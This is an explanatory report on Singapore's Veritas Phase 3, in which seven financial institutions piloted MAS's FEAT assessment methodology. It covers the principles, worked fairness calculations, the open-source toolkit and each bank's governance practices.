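# Veritas Phase 3: how seven financial institutions piloted Singapore's FEAT assessment methodology (2023)

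## What was Veritas Phase 3, and where did it come from?

Veritas is a project in which the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, works with banks, insurers and technology firms on ways to check that financial institutions use artificial intelligence responsibly. The standard is a set of principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) that MAS issued in 2018. In the first two phases, project members wrote a procedure for checking one AI system at a time against those principles. MAS calls it the FEAT assessment methodology, or sometimes the Veritas methodology. In Phase 3, six banks and one insurer tried to fit it into the rules and approvals they already used to control their AI.

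MAS announced the results on 26 June 2023 in a release reproduced in full in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore-Led Industry Consortium Releases Toolkit For Responsible Use* (2023). The announcement accompanied version 2.0 of the Veritas Toolkit, open-source software that supports the assessment, and a white paper on what the seven institutions had learnt. The institutions were the American bank BNY Mellon; the London-based banks HSBC and Standard Chartered; the Singaporean banks DBS, OCBC and United Overseas Bank (UOB); and the insurer Singapore Life (Singlife). The consortium also added two use cases, each an application of AI to one business task. The reinsurer Swiss Re looked at the transparency of an underwriting system, and Google looked at the detection of fraudulent payments on Google Pay in India.

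The release's headline and opening paragraphs are about the toolkit, and so was the coverage, including Privacy World's *Singapore Releases Responsible AI Toolkit for Finance Sector* (2023). The release gives the pilots one paragraph, with three short lessons on consistency across countries, matching governance to risk, and training. But the pilots were the newer part. Veritas had already published methods and code twice, but not an account of institutions trying to build those methods into their own governance.

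### The FEAT principles

MAS published the principles on 12 November 2018, five years before the pilots reported. It had drafted them with a committee of senior people from industry. David Hardoon, then MAS's chief data officer, and Hsieh Fu Hua, a co-founder of PrimePartners, co-chaired the committee. Financial institutions, industry associations, technology providers and academics contributed views. The principles were meant to guide firms that offer financial products and services and to strengthen their internal governance of data, according to the release that Mondo Visione published as *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles To Promote Responsible Use* (2018).

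The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the wording of all fourteen principles in an annex to *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*. The principles apply to decisions that rely on "AIDA", short for artificial intelligence and data analytics, and the Veritas papers use the same term for the systems they assess. The term is broader than "AI" as most people now use it, since data analytics can include a conventional statistical credit score as well as a machine-learning model.

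Four of the principles cover fairness, including one that AIDA-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups "unless these decisions can be justified". Two cover ethics, including one that a firm should hold these decisions to at least the ethical standards it applies to human ones. Five cover accountability. A typical one is that an appropriate authority inside the firm should approve the use of AIDA in decision-making. The remaining three cover transparency and include a customer's right to a clear explanation, on request, of what data about them went into a decision and how it affected the outcome.

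The FEAT principles are guidance, not law, and each firm decides how to follow them. PwC's *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018), a summary from the month after MAS published the principles, explains that firms should consider them when designing or reviewing internal frameworks, and should set stricter requirements for systems whose decisions matter more. FEAT is still guidance, but MAS has since added firmer guidelines on AI risk management. It proposed these in November 2025, intending them to complement the FEAT principles, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's briefing. MAS issued the guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they take effect a year later, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

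### What the principles left open

A compliance officer who read the fourteen principles in 2018 would have agreed with most of them and then wondered how to apply them. In an invented example, a lender's scoring model approves 70 of every 100 applicants from one group and 60 of every 100 from another. The officer would have to decide whether the model systematically disadvantages the second group.

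Whether a lending model disadvantages one group depends on what the lender compares. The model may approve one group less often overall, yet approve applicants who would have repaid equally often in both groups. The FEAT principles do not choose between these measures. Even if the lender uses approval rates, the principles set no threshold for an unacceptable gap, so one bank may treat a ten-point gap as serious while another treats it as negligible. If the lender argues that differences in income justify the gap, the principles do not specify what evidence it needs or who besides the lender should review that evidence.

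So the method, the threshold and the means of verification were all missing. The principles under the other headings are similarly unspecific. Firms should review their data and models "regularly", which could mean every quarter or every decade. Under one of the two ethics principles, a firm's use of AIDA should match its own standards, values and codes of conduct, so two banks could run an identical model and only the one with the stricter code would be in breach.

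Some of this looseness was probably deliberate and sensible. The same text had to apply to global banks and small fintech companies, and to marketing models as well as models that reject loan applications. A single numerical threshold for all of them would have been arbitrary. But the looseness also meant that a firm could say in good faith that it followed FEAT, and nobody, including the firm, could check.

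### Phases 1 and 2: building the method

MAS launched Veritas on 13 November 2019, a year and a day after the principles, to provide what it called a "verifiable way" of building them into AIDA systems. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *MAS partners financial industry to create framework for responsible use of AI* (2019) lists the consortium's 17 initial members: MAS itself, the accounting and consulting firm EY, SGInnovate (which brought in outside AI experts) and 14 financial institutions. Of the seven institutions in the later pilots, all but OCBC and Singlife were initial members. EY was to work with MAS on the framework and metrics, and the members planned to start with customer marketing, risk scoring and fraud detection.

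When Phase 1 began in May 2020, eight more organisations had joined, bringing the total to 25, and fraud detection was temporarily off the list. Two teams shared the work, according to the MAS announcement in Finextra's *Monetary Authority of Singapore begins collation of 'fairness' metrics*. UOB and the AI company Element AI took credit risk scoring, where a model might shut some groups out of borrowing. HSBC, IAG Firemark Labs (part of an Australian insurer) and the Gradient Institute (an Australian research body) took customer marketing, where a model determines who hears about which product. Sopnendu Mohanty, MAS's chief fintech officer, described Veritas at this point as offering "a mathematical way to validate" systems against all four FEAT headings.

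Phase 1 delivered something narrower. On 6 January 2021 MAS announced two white papers with a five-part method for assessing fairness, along with open-source code for the two use cases (Mondo Visione, *Veritas Initiative Addresses Implementation Challenges In The Responsible Use Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). It left ethics, accountability and transparency for later. Fairness was the natural starting point for a mathematical method because it offers quantities to compare, such as approval rates or error rates between groups. It is much less obvious how to measure whether a bank's board knows enough about its models.

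Phase 2 covered the remaining headings and added insurance. On 4 February 2022, the consortium, which then had 27 members, published five white papers and version 1.0 of the toolkit. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI* (2022) lists the five papers. The main one, Veritas Document 3, covers the whole methodology, Documents 3A, 3B and 3C cover its parts, and Document 4 collects the case studies. The MAS release in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore-Led Industry Consortium Publishes Assessment Methodologies* (2022) names the four teams that divided the work.

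| Work in Phase 2 | Team | Where the team applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness method, revised (Document 3A) | Swiss Re, Accenture | Predictive underwriting in insurance |
| Ethics and accountability method (Document 3B) | UOB, AXA, Accenture | Customer marketing; insurance fraud detection |
| Transparency method (Document 3C) | Standard Chartered, HSBC, Truera | Credit risk scoring; customer marketing |
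| Toolkit 1.0 | Accenture, Bank of China, with support from BNY Mellon, HSBC, Standard Chartered and UOB | Automated fairness metrics |

The ethics and accountability method added measurement to the qualitative practices that institutions had relied on until then. The transparency method helped institutions decide whether a machine-learning model needed explaining, how fully, and whether to explain it to staff or to people outside the firm. The consortium also wrote a checklist covering all of FEAT for institutions to use while developing AIDA software, and the toolkit came with plug-ins for connecting it to a firm's IT systems. By early 2022, then, the methods fit into the work of the people who build models, but it was unclear whether they fit into the work of the people who approve them. MAS said in the same release that the next phase would include pilots with selected members to integrate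 the methods into their existing governance frameworks.

### Phase 3: who did what

The consortium had grown to 31 members by June 2023. The consulting firm Accenture and Bank of China were again the main developers of the toolkit, and BNY Mellon, DBS, OCBC and UOB helped to test it. This testing was separate from the governance pilots, although MAS uses the word "pilot" for both and all four testers were also among the seven pilot institutions. The other three, HSBC, Standard Chartered and Singlife, worked on integrating the methodology with their governance, and Mondo Visione's text of the release does not name them as testers of the software.

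Version 1.0 of the toolkit covered fairness. MAS announced version 2.0 as an improvement that added assessment methods for ethics, accountability and transparency. On PyPI, the public index of Python software, the developers' *Veritas Toolkit* page describes the package as a diagnosis tool for fairness and transparency only. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a toolkit can include a questionnaire on ethics without computing anything about it. But the package does not determine whether a firm is accountable for its models, and code probably could not.

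MAS had also worked with the software companies IBM and SAS to build the toolkit into products they sell to financial firms. It promised that in the years ahead it would offer training in responsible AI and help more institutions adopt the method.

MAS had described the participants in 2022 as "selected" members, and at least four of the seven had helped develop the method. UOB had worked on the fairness metrics for credit scoring in Phase 1 and on ethics and accountability in Phase 2. HSBC had also taken part in both phases, Standard Chartered had worked on transparency, and BNY Mellon had supported the first toolkit. DBS, OCBC and Singlife are not recorded in the earlier announcements as having had such a role. If a bank that helped write the method found it hard to fit into its governance, a newcomer is unlikely to find it easier. Success at such a bank is weaker evidence that a newcomer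 would succeed, because the newcomer would have to learn what the bank's staff already knew.

### Why integration is a separate problem

Internal AI governance is the set of policies, roles, approvals and reviews by which an institution controls its own AI systems. In banks it usually builds on model risk management, the practice of validating, approving and monitoring quantitative models. A bank that receives the FEAT methodology therefore already has forms, committees and reviewers who can reject a model, and it has to work out where in that process to add the new questions.

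Data scientists at a bank might download the toolkit, run a fairness test on a new credit-scoring model, and find a gap between two groups of applicants. If no policy requires them to report the gap, they may never tell anyone. If they do report it, someone needs the authority to decide whether the bank can justify it and to delay the launch if necessary, preferably someone who didn't build the model and whose sales don't depend on it. As applicants and the economy change, the result becomes outdated, so someone also has to repeat the test and know which results should raise an alarm. If any of these people is missing, the model can still go live unchanged, even if the published method is flawless.

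Existing model validation covers only some of this. A validator typically checks whether a credit model predicts defaults accurately and will continue to do so. A FEAT assessment also covers whether the bank can justify using a given personal attribute as an input, and a very accurate model may fail on that point. Validators may have neither the training nor the mandate to judge this. The bank can expand their role or set up a separate responsible AI review, which would add another committee that might reach a different verdict on the same model.

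No test of a model can satisfy the five accountability principles, which concern what the institution does around the model. Management and the board have to know where the firm uses AIDA. Customers need a channel for questions and appeals, and the firm has to consider any verified, relevant information they provide when it conducts its review. The firm is as responsible for models it buys as for models it builds. These duties fall to customer service, procurement and the company secretary's office, where few people will use fairness-metrics software.

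A consortium can write one method and one toolkit for everybody, but each of the seven institutions had to work out its own approval chain. Their committees differ between banks such as HSBC and OCBC, and differ again at insurers.

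## What does a FEAT assessment ask an institution to do?

Suppose a bank has developed a model that scores applicants for personal loans and approves everyone above a cutoff. For a FEAT assessment, the people who designed, built and run the model answer questions about it and supply evidence. An assessor independent of them then judges how closely the system follows the principles. The first version of the fairness method alone had 18 questions, according to *Assessing AI fairness in finance* (McCalman, 2021). Lachlan McCalman works at the Gradient Institute, which helped write that version.

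The questions cover the whole life of the system. The 2022 checklist accompanies software development, and the revised fairness method has checkpoints at each stage. Swiss Re's *A journey into Responsible AI*, the reinsurer's account of that revision, lists the stages as system design, preparation of input data, building and validation, and deployment and monitoring. For the loan model, the bank would decide at the design stage what counts as fair, check its lending records before training, and compare results between groups before launch and again afterwards. Starting early is easier, because a team that discovers at validation that it never collected the data for a fairness test has few good options.

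A large bank may have hundreds of models, too many to assess in full. McCalman suggests sorting them by how complex and autonomous they are, how much damage their mistakes do and how many people they affect. A model that only informs future research might be exempt. Swiss Re also argues for this approach, because customers ultimately pay for the assessments. A model that automatically turns down loan applicants would be a high priority for any institution, so the example here gets a full assessment.

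### The five parts of the fairness method

The first version of the method groups the fairness questions under five headings, A to E. These headings appear in *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, a 2021 slide deck by Li Xuchun of MAS's AI Development Office.

Part A is "Describe system objectives and context". The bank writes down what the model is for, whom it affects and what fairness would mean in this case. McCalman calls this staking a claim. To make fairness easier to define, the model's owners start from harms and benefits and derive a measure from them. A loan benefits someone who can repay it, and a refusal harms them. An approval may harm someone who can't repay. These harms are hard to add up. Most standard fairness measures weight all harms equally, though a cancelled credit card is a nuisance to a wealthy customer and can be devastating to one in temporary hardship.

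In Part B, the bank examines its data and models for unintended bias. A lender's records show repayment only for people who got a loan, so if loan officers used to refuse most applicants from some group, the model has few examples of how that group repays. Part C, "Measure disadvantage", involves calculations, which the next sub-section works through.

Part D is about justifying the use of personal attributes, such as age or gender, as inputs. A model that doesn't use gender can still produce a gap between men and women if its other inputs are correlated with gender. To test for that gap, the bank needs to know applicants' gender even if the model never uses it. EY makes the same point about fairness metrics in general. This need can conflict with data minimisation, the rule that a firm should hold no more personal data than it needs. Swiss Re says industry and regulators should provide more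 clarity on the conflict.

Part E covers monitoring. The bank has to show how it would notice if the model began to treat a group worse after launch, for example because a recession had changed who was applying.

In Li's outline, the team sets the scope, adapts the questions, gathers information, and chooses its measures and justifies them in writing. It then completes the analysis, produces a self-assessment report and responds to feedback from colleagues. External reporting can follow. Choosing the measures before seeing the results is sensible, because a bank that computes everything first can pick the most flattering number.

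### A worked calculation

The figures below are invented. They describe what the loan model does with applicants from two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 350 |
| Approved, and would repay | 640 | 245 |
| Approved, but would not repay | 40 | 15 |
| Total approved | 680 | 260 |

The simplest comparison is between approval rates. EY calls equality on this measure demographic parity:

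Approval gap = (approved in A ÷ applicants in A) − (approved in B ÷ applicants in B) = 680/1,000 − 260/500 = 68% − 52% = 16 percentage points.

The bank could instead look only at people who would repay. Equality here goes by the name of equal opportunity:

Equal-opportunity gap = (approved repayers in A ÷ all repayers in A) − (approved repayers in B ÷ all repayers in B) = 640/800 − 245/350 = 80% − 70% = 10 points.

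Someone who cares mainly about access to credit will focus on the 16-point gap, particularly if past disadvantage caused group B's lower repayment rate. A lender would probably focus on the 10-point gap, arguing that it is entitled to refuse people who won't repay but has a duty not to reject creditworthy applicants more often in one group than in the other.

Another measure, the share of approved people who would repay, is almost the same for both groups, at 94.1% in group A and 94.2% in group B. The bank could reasonably say that an approval means the same thing in both groups.

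It can't satisfy all three measures at once unless it refuses everyone who would repay. Suppose it left group A's approvals unchanged and closed the 16-point and 10-point gaps exactly. It would have to approve 80 more people from group B, of whom 35 would repay and 45 would not. The share of group B's approved borrowers who fail to repay would then rise from about 6% to about 18%, while group A's stayed at 6%. Changing group A's approvals as well wouldn't help, because 80% of group A's applicants would repay and only 70% of group B's. If the two groups have equal rates on the first two measures, the shares of their approved borrowers who repay will always be in a ratio of 8 to 7.

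The threshold matters as much as the measure. One common convention is the four-fifths rule, under which the worse-off group's rate should be at least 80% of the better-off group's. The loan model fails this rule on approval rates, since 52/68 is 76%, but passes on approval rates among people who would repay, since 70/80 is 87.5%. If the bank instead compares wrongful refusals among those same people, the model fails badly on the same decisions, because group B's rate of 30% is one and a half times group A's 20%.

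Swiss Re's example for the 2022 papers uses synthetic data on a hypothetical insurer, whose model picks existing customers for a simplified life insurance application. The insurer's fairness objective is that the rate at which the model wrongly leaves out eligible customers shouldn't differ by more than 20% between subgroups. The model met this objective for ethnicity but not for gender, because it wrongly left out men at a higher rate than women. The insurer fixed this by setting different cutoffs for men and women. The new cutoffs brought the ratio within the limit but made gender part of the decision, which the insurer would have to justify under the principle on personal attributes. Some jurisdictions might not allow it.

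A real lender wouldn't have all the data in the table, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It therefore has to estimate the equal-opportunity gap, perhaps from how those people handled credit elsewhere. The approval gap needs no such estimate, which is a practical argument for using it.

The method doesn't prescribe a fairness measure because, according to McCalman, each one implies an ethical position, and no general procedure could list the right position for every system. The method therefore separates the question of what is fair in a given situation from the question of whether the system meets its owners' stated fairness objectives. An expert assessor can answer the second question from the evidence. For the first, McCalman relies on the bank sharing parts of the assessment with affected people, ethics panels, regulators or the public.

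This is a reasonable division of labour, and probably the only workable one for a method that covers both marketing and credit, but it is also the method's weakest point. The bank has an interest in choosing a measure it already meets, and sharing the assessment is voluntary. If nobody outside sees the choice, only the bank's own assessor and colleagues can challenge it. Disclosure was also a problem for the first case studies, which used synthetic and open data because publishing a real assessment would have revealed confidential details about systems and customers, although banks in the team assessed similar systems internally.

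### Ethics and accountability

Ethics provides fewer numbers than fairness does, but one of its principles compares the model's decisions with human ones, which a bank can measure. For example, the bank could give loan officers and the model the same past applications and compare their mistakes, or count how often a human reviewer overturns a refusal. The 2022 method is meant to add measurement to written policies, and a bank needs this sort of evidence to do that.

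Li divides accountability into internal accountability, to management and the board, and external accountability, to the people whose data the firm uses. Internally, the bank would show who approved the loan model, whether that person had the authority to approve it, and what the board knows about it. Externally, it would show that a rejected applicant's appeal can succeed. If an applicant proves that a recorded default belongs to someone else, somebody at the bank must be able to change the outcome.

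Most of this evidence consists of documents and records, and counting them can mislead. A bank might find that all of its models have a signed approval form, which is useful to know but doesn't show that anyone read the forms before signing.

### How much explanation, and for whom

The transparency method helps a firm decide how much to explain and to whom, so the bank starts by working out who needs to understand the loan model and why.

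Inside the bank, a validator needs to know how the model behaves overall, including which inputs matter most and whether any has an implausible effect. A loan officer handling a complaint needs the reasons for one decision. The people who approve the model need less technical detail than the validator, but they need more than a statement that the model is accurate because they have to judge its risks.

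Under the principles, a bank should at least tell customers that it uses AIDA and, on request, explain a decision and what it means for them. For a refused applicant, a useful answer might be that high card balances and a short credit history lowered the score. A chart of 40 inputs and their weights would be less helpful, even though it contains more information. However, if a bank tells a customer exactly why it blocked a payment as suspicious, it may teach a fraudster how to get the next one through. The bank therefore has to decide how much to explain and defend that decision, much as it does with its choice of fairness measure.

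### What the software computes

The toolkit does the calculations in this process. Its pages on PyPI describe the functions in each version.

| Function | What it produces | Toolkit 1.0 | Toolkit 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Performance and fairness metrics | Yes | Yes |
| Trade-off | How performance and fairness vary against each other | Yes | Yes |
| Feature importance | The effect of leaving out a protected attribute | Yes | Yes |
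| Compile | One file with all the results | Yes | Yes |
| Root cause | The inputs that contribute most to a bias | No | Yes |
| Mitigate | Corrections, for example by reweighting data or moving cutoffs | No | Yes |
| Explain | Explanations of the whole model and of single decisions | No | Yes |

For a bank's validator, the explain function can plot how predictions change as one input varies, or scramble an input to measure how much accuracy the model loses. For the loan officer, it can break down the prediction for one applicant, but someone still has to put that breakdown into words the applicant will understand.

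Before running the software, the user has to enter the bank's judgements as settings, including which groups to compare, what threshold to apply, whether the concern is with eligible people or a wider set, and how serious the impact is. The example code for version 1.0 on PyPI compares applicants by sex and marital status and uses equal opportunity as the fairness measure. In the version 2.0 example, the user doesn't specify a fairness measure, and the software selects the main one automatically. This is convenient, but a hurried analyst could end up with a measure that nobody at the bank has chosen or defended. The evaluate function also computes all the metrics together, so a user can look at the results before choosing a measure.

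People do the remaining work by filling in a questionnaire. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, a guide to a Singaporean testing toolkit that now includes Veritas, lists the Veritas fairness and transparency test as a technical test and refers users to separate Veritas process checklists.

### The two use cases of 2023

The two demonstrations that accompanied the pilots applied the method beyond bank lending. Swiss Re, which had tested the fairness of AI-based underwriting in 2022, now examined its transparency. According to the MAS release in Mondo Visione, the company reflected on the additional value that transparency could bring to customers and insurers. Such value is plausible, since a customer who knows why an insurer wants more medical information can supply it, and an underwriter who can see the basis for a model's output can notice when it is unsound. The release doesn't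 quantify the benefit, and Swiss Re has a commercial interest in finding one because it sells such systems to insurers.

Google applied the FEAT methods to detecting fraudulent payments on Google Pay in India. The harm differs from that in lending because an error usually hurts an honest user whose payment the system stops. A natural fairness measure would be how often the system stops honest users' payments in each group, and approval rates would be of little use.

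Mondo Visione reports that Google also mapped its own AI principles, processes and practices against the FEAT methods. Any large firm that operates in many countries would face a similar task, since it will already have internal rules and won't want to run a separate review for Singapore. The firm can find that an existing review already answers a FEAT question. But it may also be tempted to match only the headings, because almost every set of AI principles has one called fairness. Google's fairness heading is a real match only if the evidence behind it would satisfy an assessor working from the FEAT questions.

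### When several systems interact

A FEAT assessment looks at one system, but a customer may deal with several. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero of the Santander AI Lab argue that individual components can all pass their checks while the combined outcome is discriminatory.

They simulated 200 credit components and two groups of applicants who were equally creditworthy. One group had thin files, meaning sparse credit records, so estimates of its creditworthiness were less certain. Each component took its estimate of an applicant and subtracted a penalty for uncertainty:

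Score = estimated creditworthiness − (caution × uncertainty).

Each component had to give applicants with the same score the same decision, and every component passed this check every time. Yet over 400 steps, as the components grew more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses, the gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 points to 41. When the researchers added a monitor that restrained components once the combined gap exceeded 5 points, the gap stayed at about 5.2.

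This is weaker evidence against the FEAT method than it looks. The simulation checks only consistency, and a FEAT assessment goes further. Each component disadvantages thin-file applicants by itself, so a bank that applied Part C to any single component and compared approval rates would find a gap, provided it treated thin-file applicants as a group. The growth in the gap is also built into the simulation, which raises the components' caution by a small random amount at each step. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues say that the simulation illustrates a mechanism and that its numbers won't carry over to real lending. They cite the FEAT principles but don't test the Veritas method.

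The general worry still holds, as a simpler invented case shows. A bank uses one model to decide whom to invite to apply for a loan, another to screen applications for fraud, and the loan model to score the rest. At each stage, members of group B get through at 90% of the rate for group A, so each model passes the four-fifths rule. Over all three stages, group B's rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73% of group A's, which is below the 80% the rule requires.

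A bank can address this within the method because it sets the scope of the assessment itself. In Part A, it could define the system as the whole path from invitation to loan. It could then compare final outcomes for everyone who was eligible at the start, and keep monitoring that comparison under Part E. Calculating an approval gap would still require only group labels and final decisions, but the data would be harder to get. People the marketing model didn't select never applied, so they don't appear in the credit department's records, and different teams usually own marketing, fraud and credit. A team that assesses only the loan model has no reason to look for the people who were left out earlier.

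## How did the seven institutions fit the assessment into their governance?

Several of the seven institutions already had their own rules for AI when the pilots began, so they connected the published methodology to what they had. DBS had adopted a framework for using data in 2019, Standard Chartered had introduced a responsible AI standard in 2021, and UOB had set up a task force to write policies that would comply with the FEAT principles.

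The MAS release in Mondo Visione lists three lessons from the pilots but doesn't attribute them to particular institutions. It leaves out where each institution put the FEAT checks, who approved the results and what obstacles arose, and it has no figures for cost, time or changed decisions. Most of the banks have since described their AI governance in interviews, policy statements and write-ups of industry awards. These accounts make it fairly clear where such checks fit into their governance now, but not which checks were introduced through the pilots.

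The institutions are describing themselves here, and a bank has obvious reasons to sound well governed. Six of the seven had helped build or test the methodology or the toolkit, so they had a stake in its success. The exception was Singlife, the only insurer, but the release records only that it took part. More detail about its experience would have been especially useful, because a bank can attach FEAT questions to model risk management, while an insurer may have to start from the way its actuaries review prices and claims. The banks' complaints are the most believable part of their accounts, because a bank gains little by announcing that a tool was too slow or that two countries' rules conflict.

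### Adding FEAT to existing reviews

UOB has given the fullest description. The *Data Ethics* page on the bank's site for the 2021 Singapore FinTech Festival describes the multidisciplinary task force. At the 2025 festival, Alvin Eng, the bank's head of enterprise AI, explained how the controls now work. UOB has put its AI rules inside its wider model risk management framework and applies the FEAT principles before a model goes live, according to The Asian Banker's *UOB strengthens responsible AI governance for enterprise deployment*.

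At UOB, the owner of a credit model is always someone from the business, not the data scientist who built it. Before launch, staff test the model, attest to the results and validate it technically. The peer reviewer must be independent of the person working on the model. An AI Ethics and Model Governance Council of in-house experts provides the first level of oversight, a Data and AI Committee the second, and the operational risk committee the third. After launch, software monitors the model for bias and for drift, which is a change in its data or performance.

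A named owner and automatic alerts make it much less likely that only one analyst will know about a gap between two groups of applicants. Eng said that nobody has an excuse for not knowing. He didn't explain what triggers a model's escalation to the next committee or say how often a committee has stopped one.

UOB monitors both demographic parity and equal opportunity. As in the invented loan example, closing the gaps on these two measures can open a gap on another. An alert is therefore only a reason to investigate, and someone still has to decide which measure matters for each product. Eng said that when a measure worsens, the bank has to make a change and justify it.

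HSBC's principles for the ethical use of data and AI also commit it to adapting its existing governance and approval processes and to taking concerns to accountable executives (HSBC, 2024). The principles apply equally to AI that HSBC buys. HSBC's *‘There’s a risk in missing the AI opportunity’* describes a governance review between the proof of concept and the pilot for any generative or otherwise novel use of AI. Only a limited number of users then get the tool, so a reviewer can object before many people depend on it.

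HSBC's principles don't mention FEAT or Veritas, even though HSBC (2021) had announced its leading role in the Phase 1 work on customer marketing. One principle rules out using AI for any purpose the bank couldn't justify if people made the decisions, which is close to the FEAT principle on human ethical standards. A global bank has little reason to cite one country's regulator in a worldwide policy, so the omission is weak evidence that HSBC dropped the methodology, though the document is no evidence that HSBC kept it.

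BNY Mellon, now called BNY, does acknowledge the connection. *Our Commitment to the Responsible, Ethical Use of Data and AI* names two outside influences on the bank's approach, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST and the bank's long membership of Veritas. It also commits BNY to approval processes, risk management and model review. According to BNY's *Technology & Innovation*, legal, privacy, information security, risk and compliance staff all take part, alongside a responsible AI department. BNY says only that Veritas has "informed" its approach, which doesn't show whether the bank adopted the questionnaire.

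### A separate council and a house framework

In Standard Chartered's *Developing safe and human centric AI*, Mohammed Rahim, then the bank's group chief data officer, described the Responsible AI Council he chaired. The council assessed each model against the bank's 2021 standard and then approved or rejected it. It met when a model needed a decision, rather than monthly, so that projects didn't have to wait. That is a reasonable way to avoid committee delays, although the council may feel some pressure to approve models when the people requesting a meeting are in a hurry.

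Rahim's first rule against bias was to keep attributes such as gender and ethnicity out of models where possible. This makes the FEAT principle on personal attributes easier to meet, because the bank has less to justify. The bank would still need to compare outcomes between groups, and Rahim didn't describe such a test.

David Hardoon, who co-chaired the committee behind the FEAT principles, became Standard Chartered's global head of AI enablement in April 2025. The Asian Banker's *Standard Chartered’s risk-first approach to scaling AI globally* reports that the bank's AI safety framework builds on FEAT and extends it into a global method. Hardoon was likely to keep his own principles, but the bank's standard predates his arrival by four years, and Rahim had also cited the bank's work with MAS on Veritas. This is good evidence that Standard Chartered kept the principles, though it is less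 clear whether its reviewers still work through the Veritas questions.

DBS assesses every use of data against its own framework, PURE (purposeful, unsurprising, respectful and explainable), according to ZDNET's *DBS Bank uncovers big data challenges with AI use*. The Edge Singapore describes PURE as how DBS adheres to FEAT. A podcast from the IIF, an association of financial firms, describes PURE as both putting FEAT into practice and going beyond FEAT.

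DBS's four plain adjectives are easier for a branch manager to remember than fourteen principles, but they help an analyst less, because "respectful" doesn't specify which approval rates to compare. DBS would need a proper fairness test alongside them, though it does at least run a course on fairness for the people who build its models.

DBS is also the only one of the seven with published figures on its reviews, though they cover generative AI projects in 2024, after the pilots. A committee on responsible data use in its operations division reviewed 18 generative AI projects between May and December, and the bank rolled them all out, according to WatersTechnology's *Asia Awards 2025* (2025). This perfect pass rate is hard to interpret. Weak projects may have dropped out earlier, or the committee may have improved the ones it saw, but a committee that approved everything without reading it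 would have the same record. The number of projects the committee changed would be more informative.

Celent (2025), in an award profile of DBS, reports that the average wait before a generative AI project produced value fell from 18 months to two or three. That counts against the fear that governance necessarily slows projects. However, the technology and the bank's experience with it were also improving, so the framework may explain only part of the improvement.

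### A fairness test that took too long

The most concrete obstacle on record comes from OCBC and concerns the software more than the committees. OCBC was relatively new to the method. The Edge Singapore reported that it was the only local bank outside the consortium when Veritas began in 2019, although it had helped formulate the FEAT principles. It joined in Phase 2.

After MAS released the first toolkit in February 2022, OCBC wanted to connect it to the systems its data scientists already used, so it made its own copy of the code and adapted it. By contrast, financial firms don't permit or approve many external AI tools for internal use, according to *On the Current and Emerging Challenges of Developing Fair and Ethical AI* (2021).

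OCBC found the fairness calculations too slow. They took about an hour and 40 minutes on a dataset of 10 million rows, and the bank cut this to 10 minutes without changing the method, according to its head of data science, Andrea Pisoni, in iTnews Asia's *OCBC tweaks MAS-led Veritas project's open-source toolkit*. For a data scientist who tries twelve versions of a model, this cuts the time spent on fairness tests from 20 hours to two. At the old speed, most people would test only the final version and skip the method's earlier checkpoints.

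Pisoni also hoped that faster tests would help developers find small groups of customers whom a model treats unfairly. Faster tests will do this, but they will also produce false alarms. In a group of 40 applicants, a gap of ten percentage points is four people, and an analyst who checks hundreds of groups will find some gaps that size by chance.

OCBC contributed its improvements to the project, whose maintainers accepted them in September 2022. The bank had never made code public before, and Pisoni's team first had to get internal approvals and answer some difficult questions. The timings are OCBC's own, but anyone can check them by running the published code. They cover credit scoring and customer marketing, not insurance. A smaller institution without engineers to rewrite the toolkit would have had to wait for someone else to do it.

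### One framework across countries

MAS's release recommends "a consistent and robust responsible AI framework that spans geographies". The difficulty is that banks work under several regulators who disagree. The Asian Banker's 2025 article on Standard Chartered contrasted the EU, which had strict rules for AI in credit scoring, with the United States, where there was no comprehensive AI law but supervisors applied existing rules on model risk. China required firms to file certain algorithms with the authorities and to keep some data in the country.

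A bank with a separate procedure for each country has to train its reviewers on each one. It may also reject a model in one country and then approve it in another, even though the reason for rejecting it applies equally to both. Standard Chartered's response is to have one team in its Chief Data Office oversee all AI use cases, following both the FEAT principles and the Hong Kong regulator's guidelines, according to Frontier Enterprise's *AI governance and risk, from Standard Chartered’s AI lead*. WatersTechnology reports that DBS's operations division instead started with Singapore and then extended its review model to China, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia and Taiwan.

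Neither approach removes a conflict between laws. Hardoon counts conflicting national rules and localisation requirements among the risks banks face, and told Frontier Enterprise that Standard Chartered tracks new requirements and responds to consultations. If customer records can't leave a country, a central team has to rely on local staff to run the fairness test on them.

A bank can use the same questions, approval roles and records in every country, but it has to choose locally which groups the assessment compares. If it uses one credit-card model in Singapore and India, for example, comparing Chinese, Malay and Indian applicants makes sense in Singapore but would be nearly useless in India, where differences between regions or castes might matter far more.

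### Matching the review to the risk

Another of MAS's lessons is to let the risk of a use case determine how much governance it gets, mainly because fully assessing every use case would take too much staff time. According to Celent, DBS has over 370 AI and machine-learning use cases. If a full assessment took ten working days, an invented figure, 370 of them would take 3,700 days, or about 17 people working for a year. Fully assessing 40 and spending half a day on each of the other 330 would take 565 days, or fewer than three people working for a year.

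As a hypothetical contrast, one model might approve or refuse personal loans, while another routes incoming letters to departments.

| | Loan-approval model | Internal document sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Typical mistake | Refuses someone who would have repaid | Sends a letter to the wrong desk |
| Who can put it right | Bank staff, if the applicant appeals | The employee who opens the letter |
| Assessment | All the FEAT questions, with results compared between groups | A short screening form |
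| Approval | A senior committee independent of the lending business | The owner's manager |
| After launch | Monthly comparison of groups | Yearly check that the use hasn't changed |

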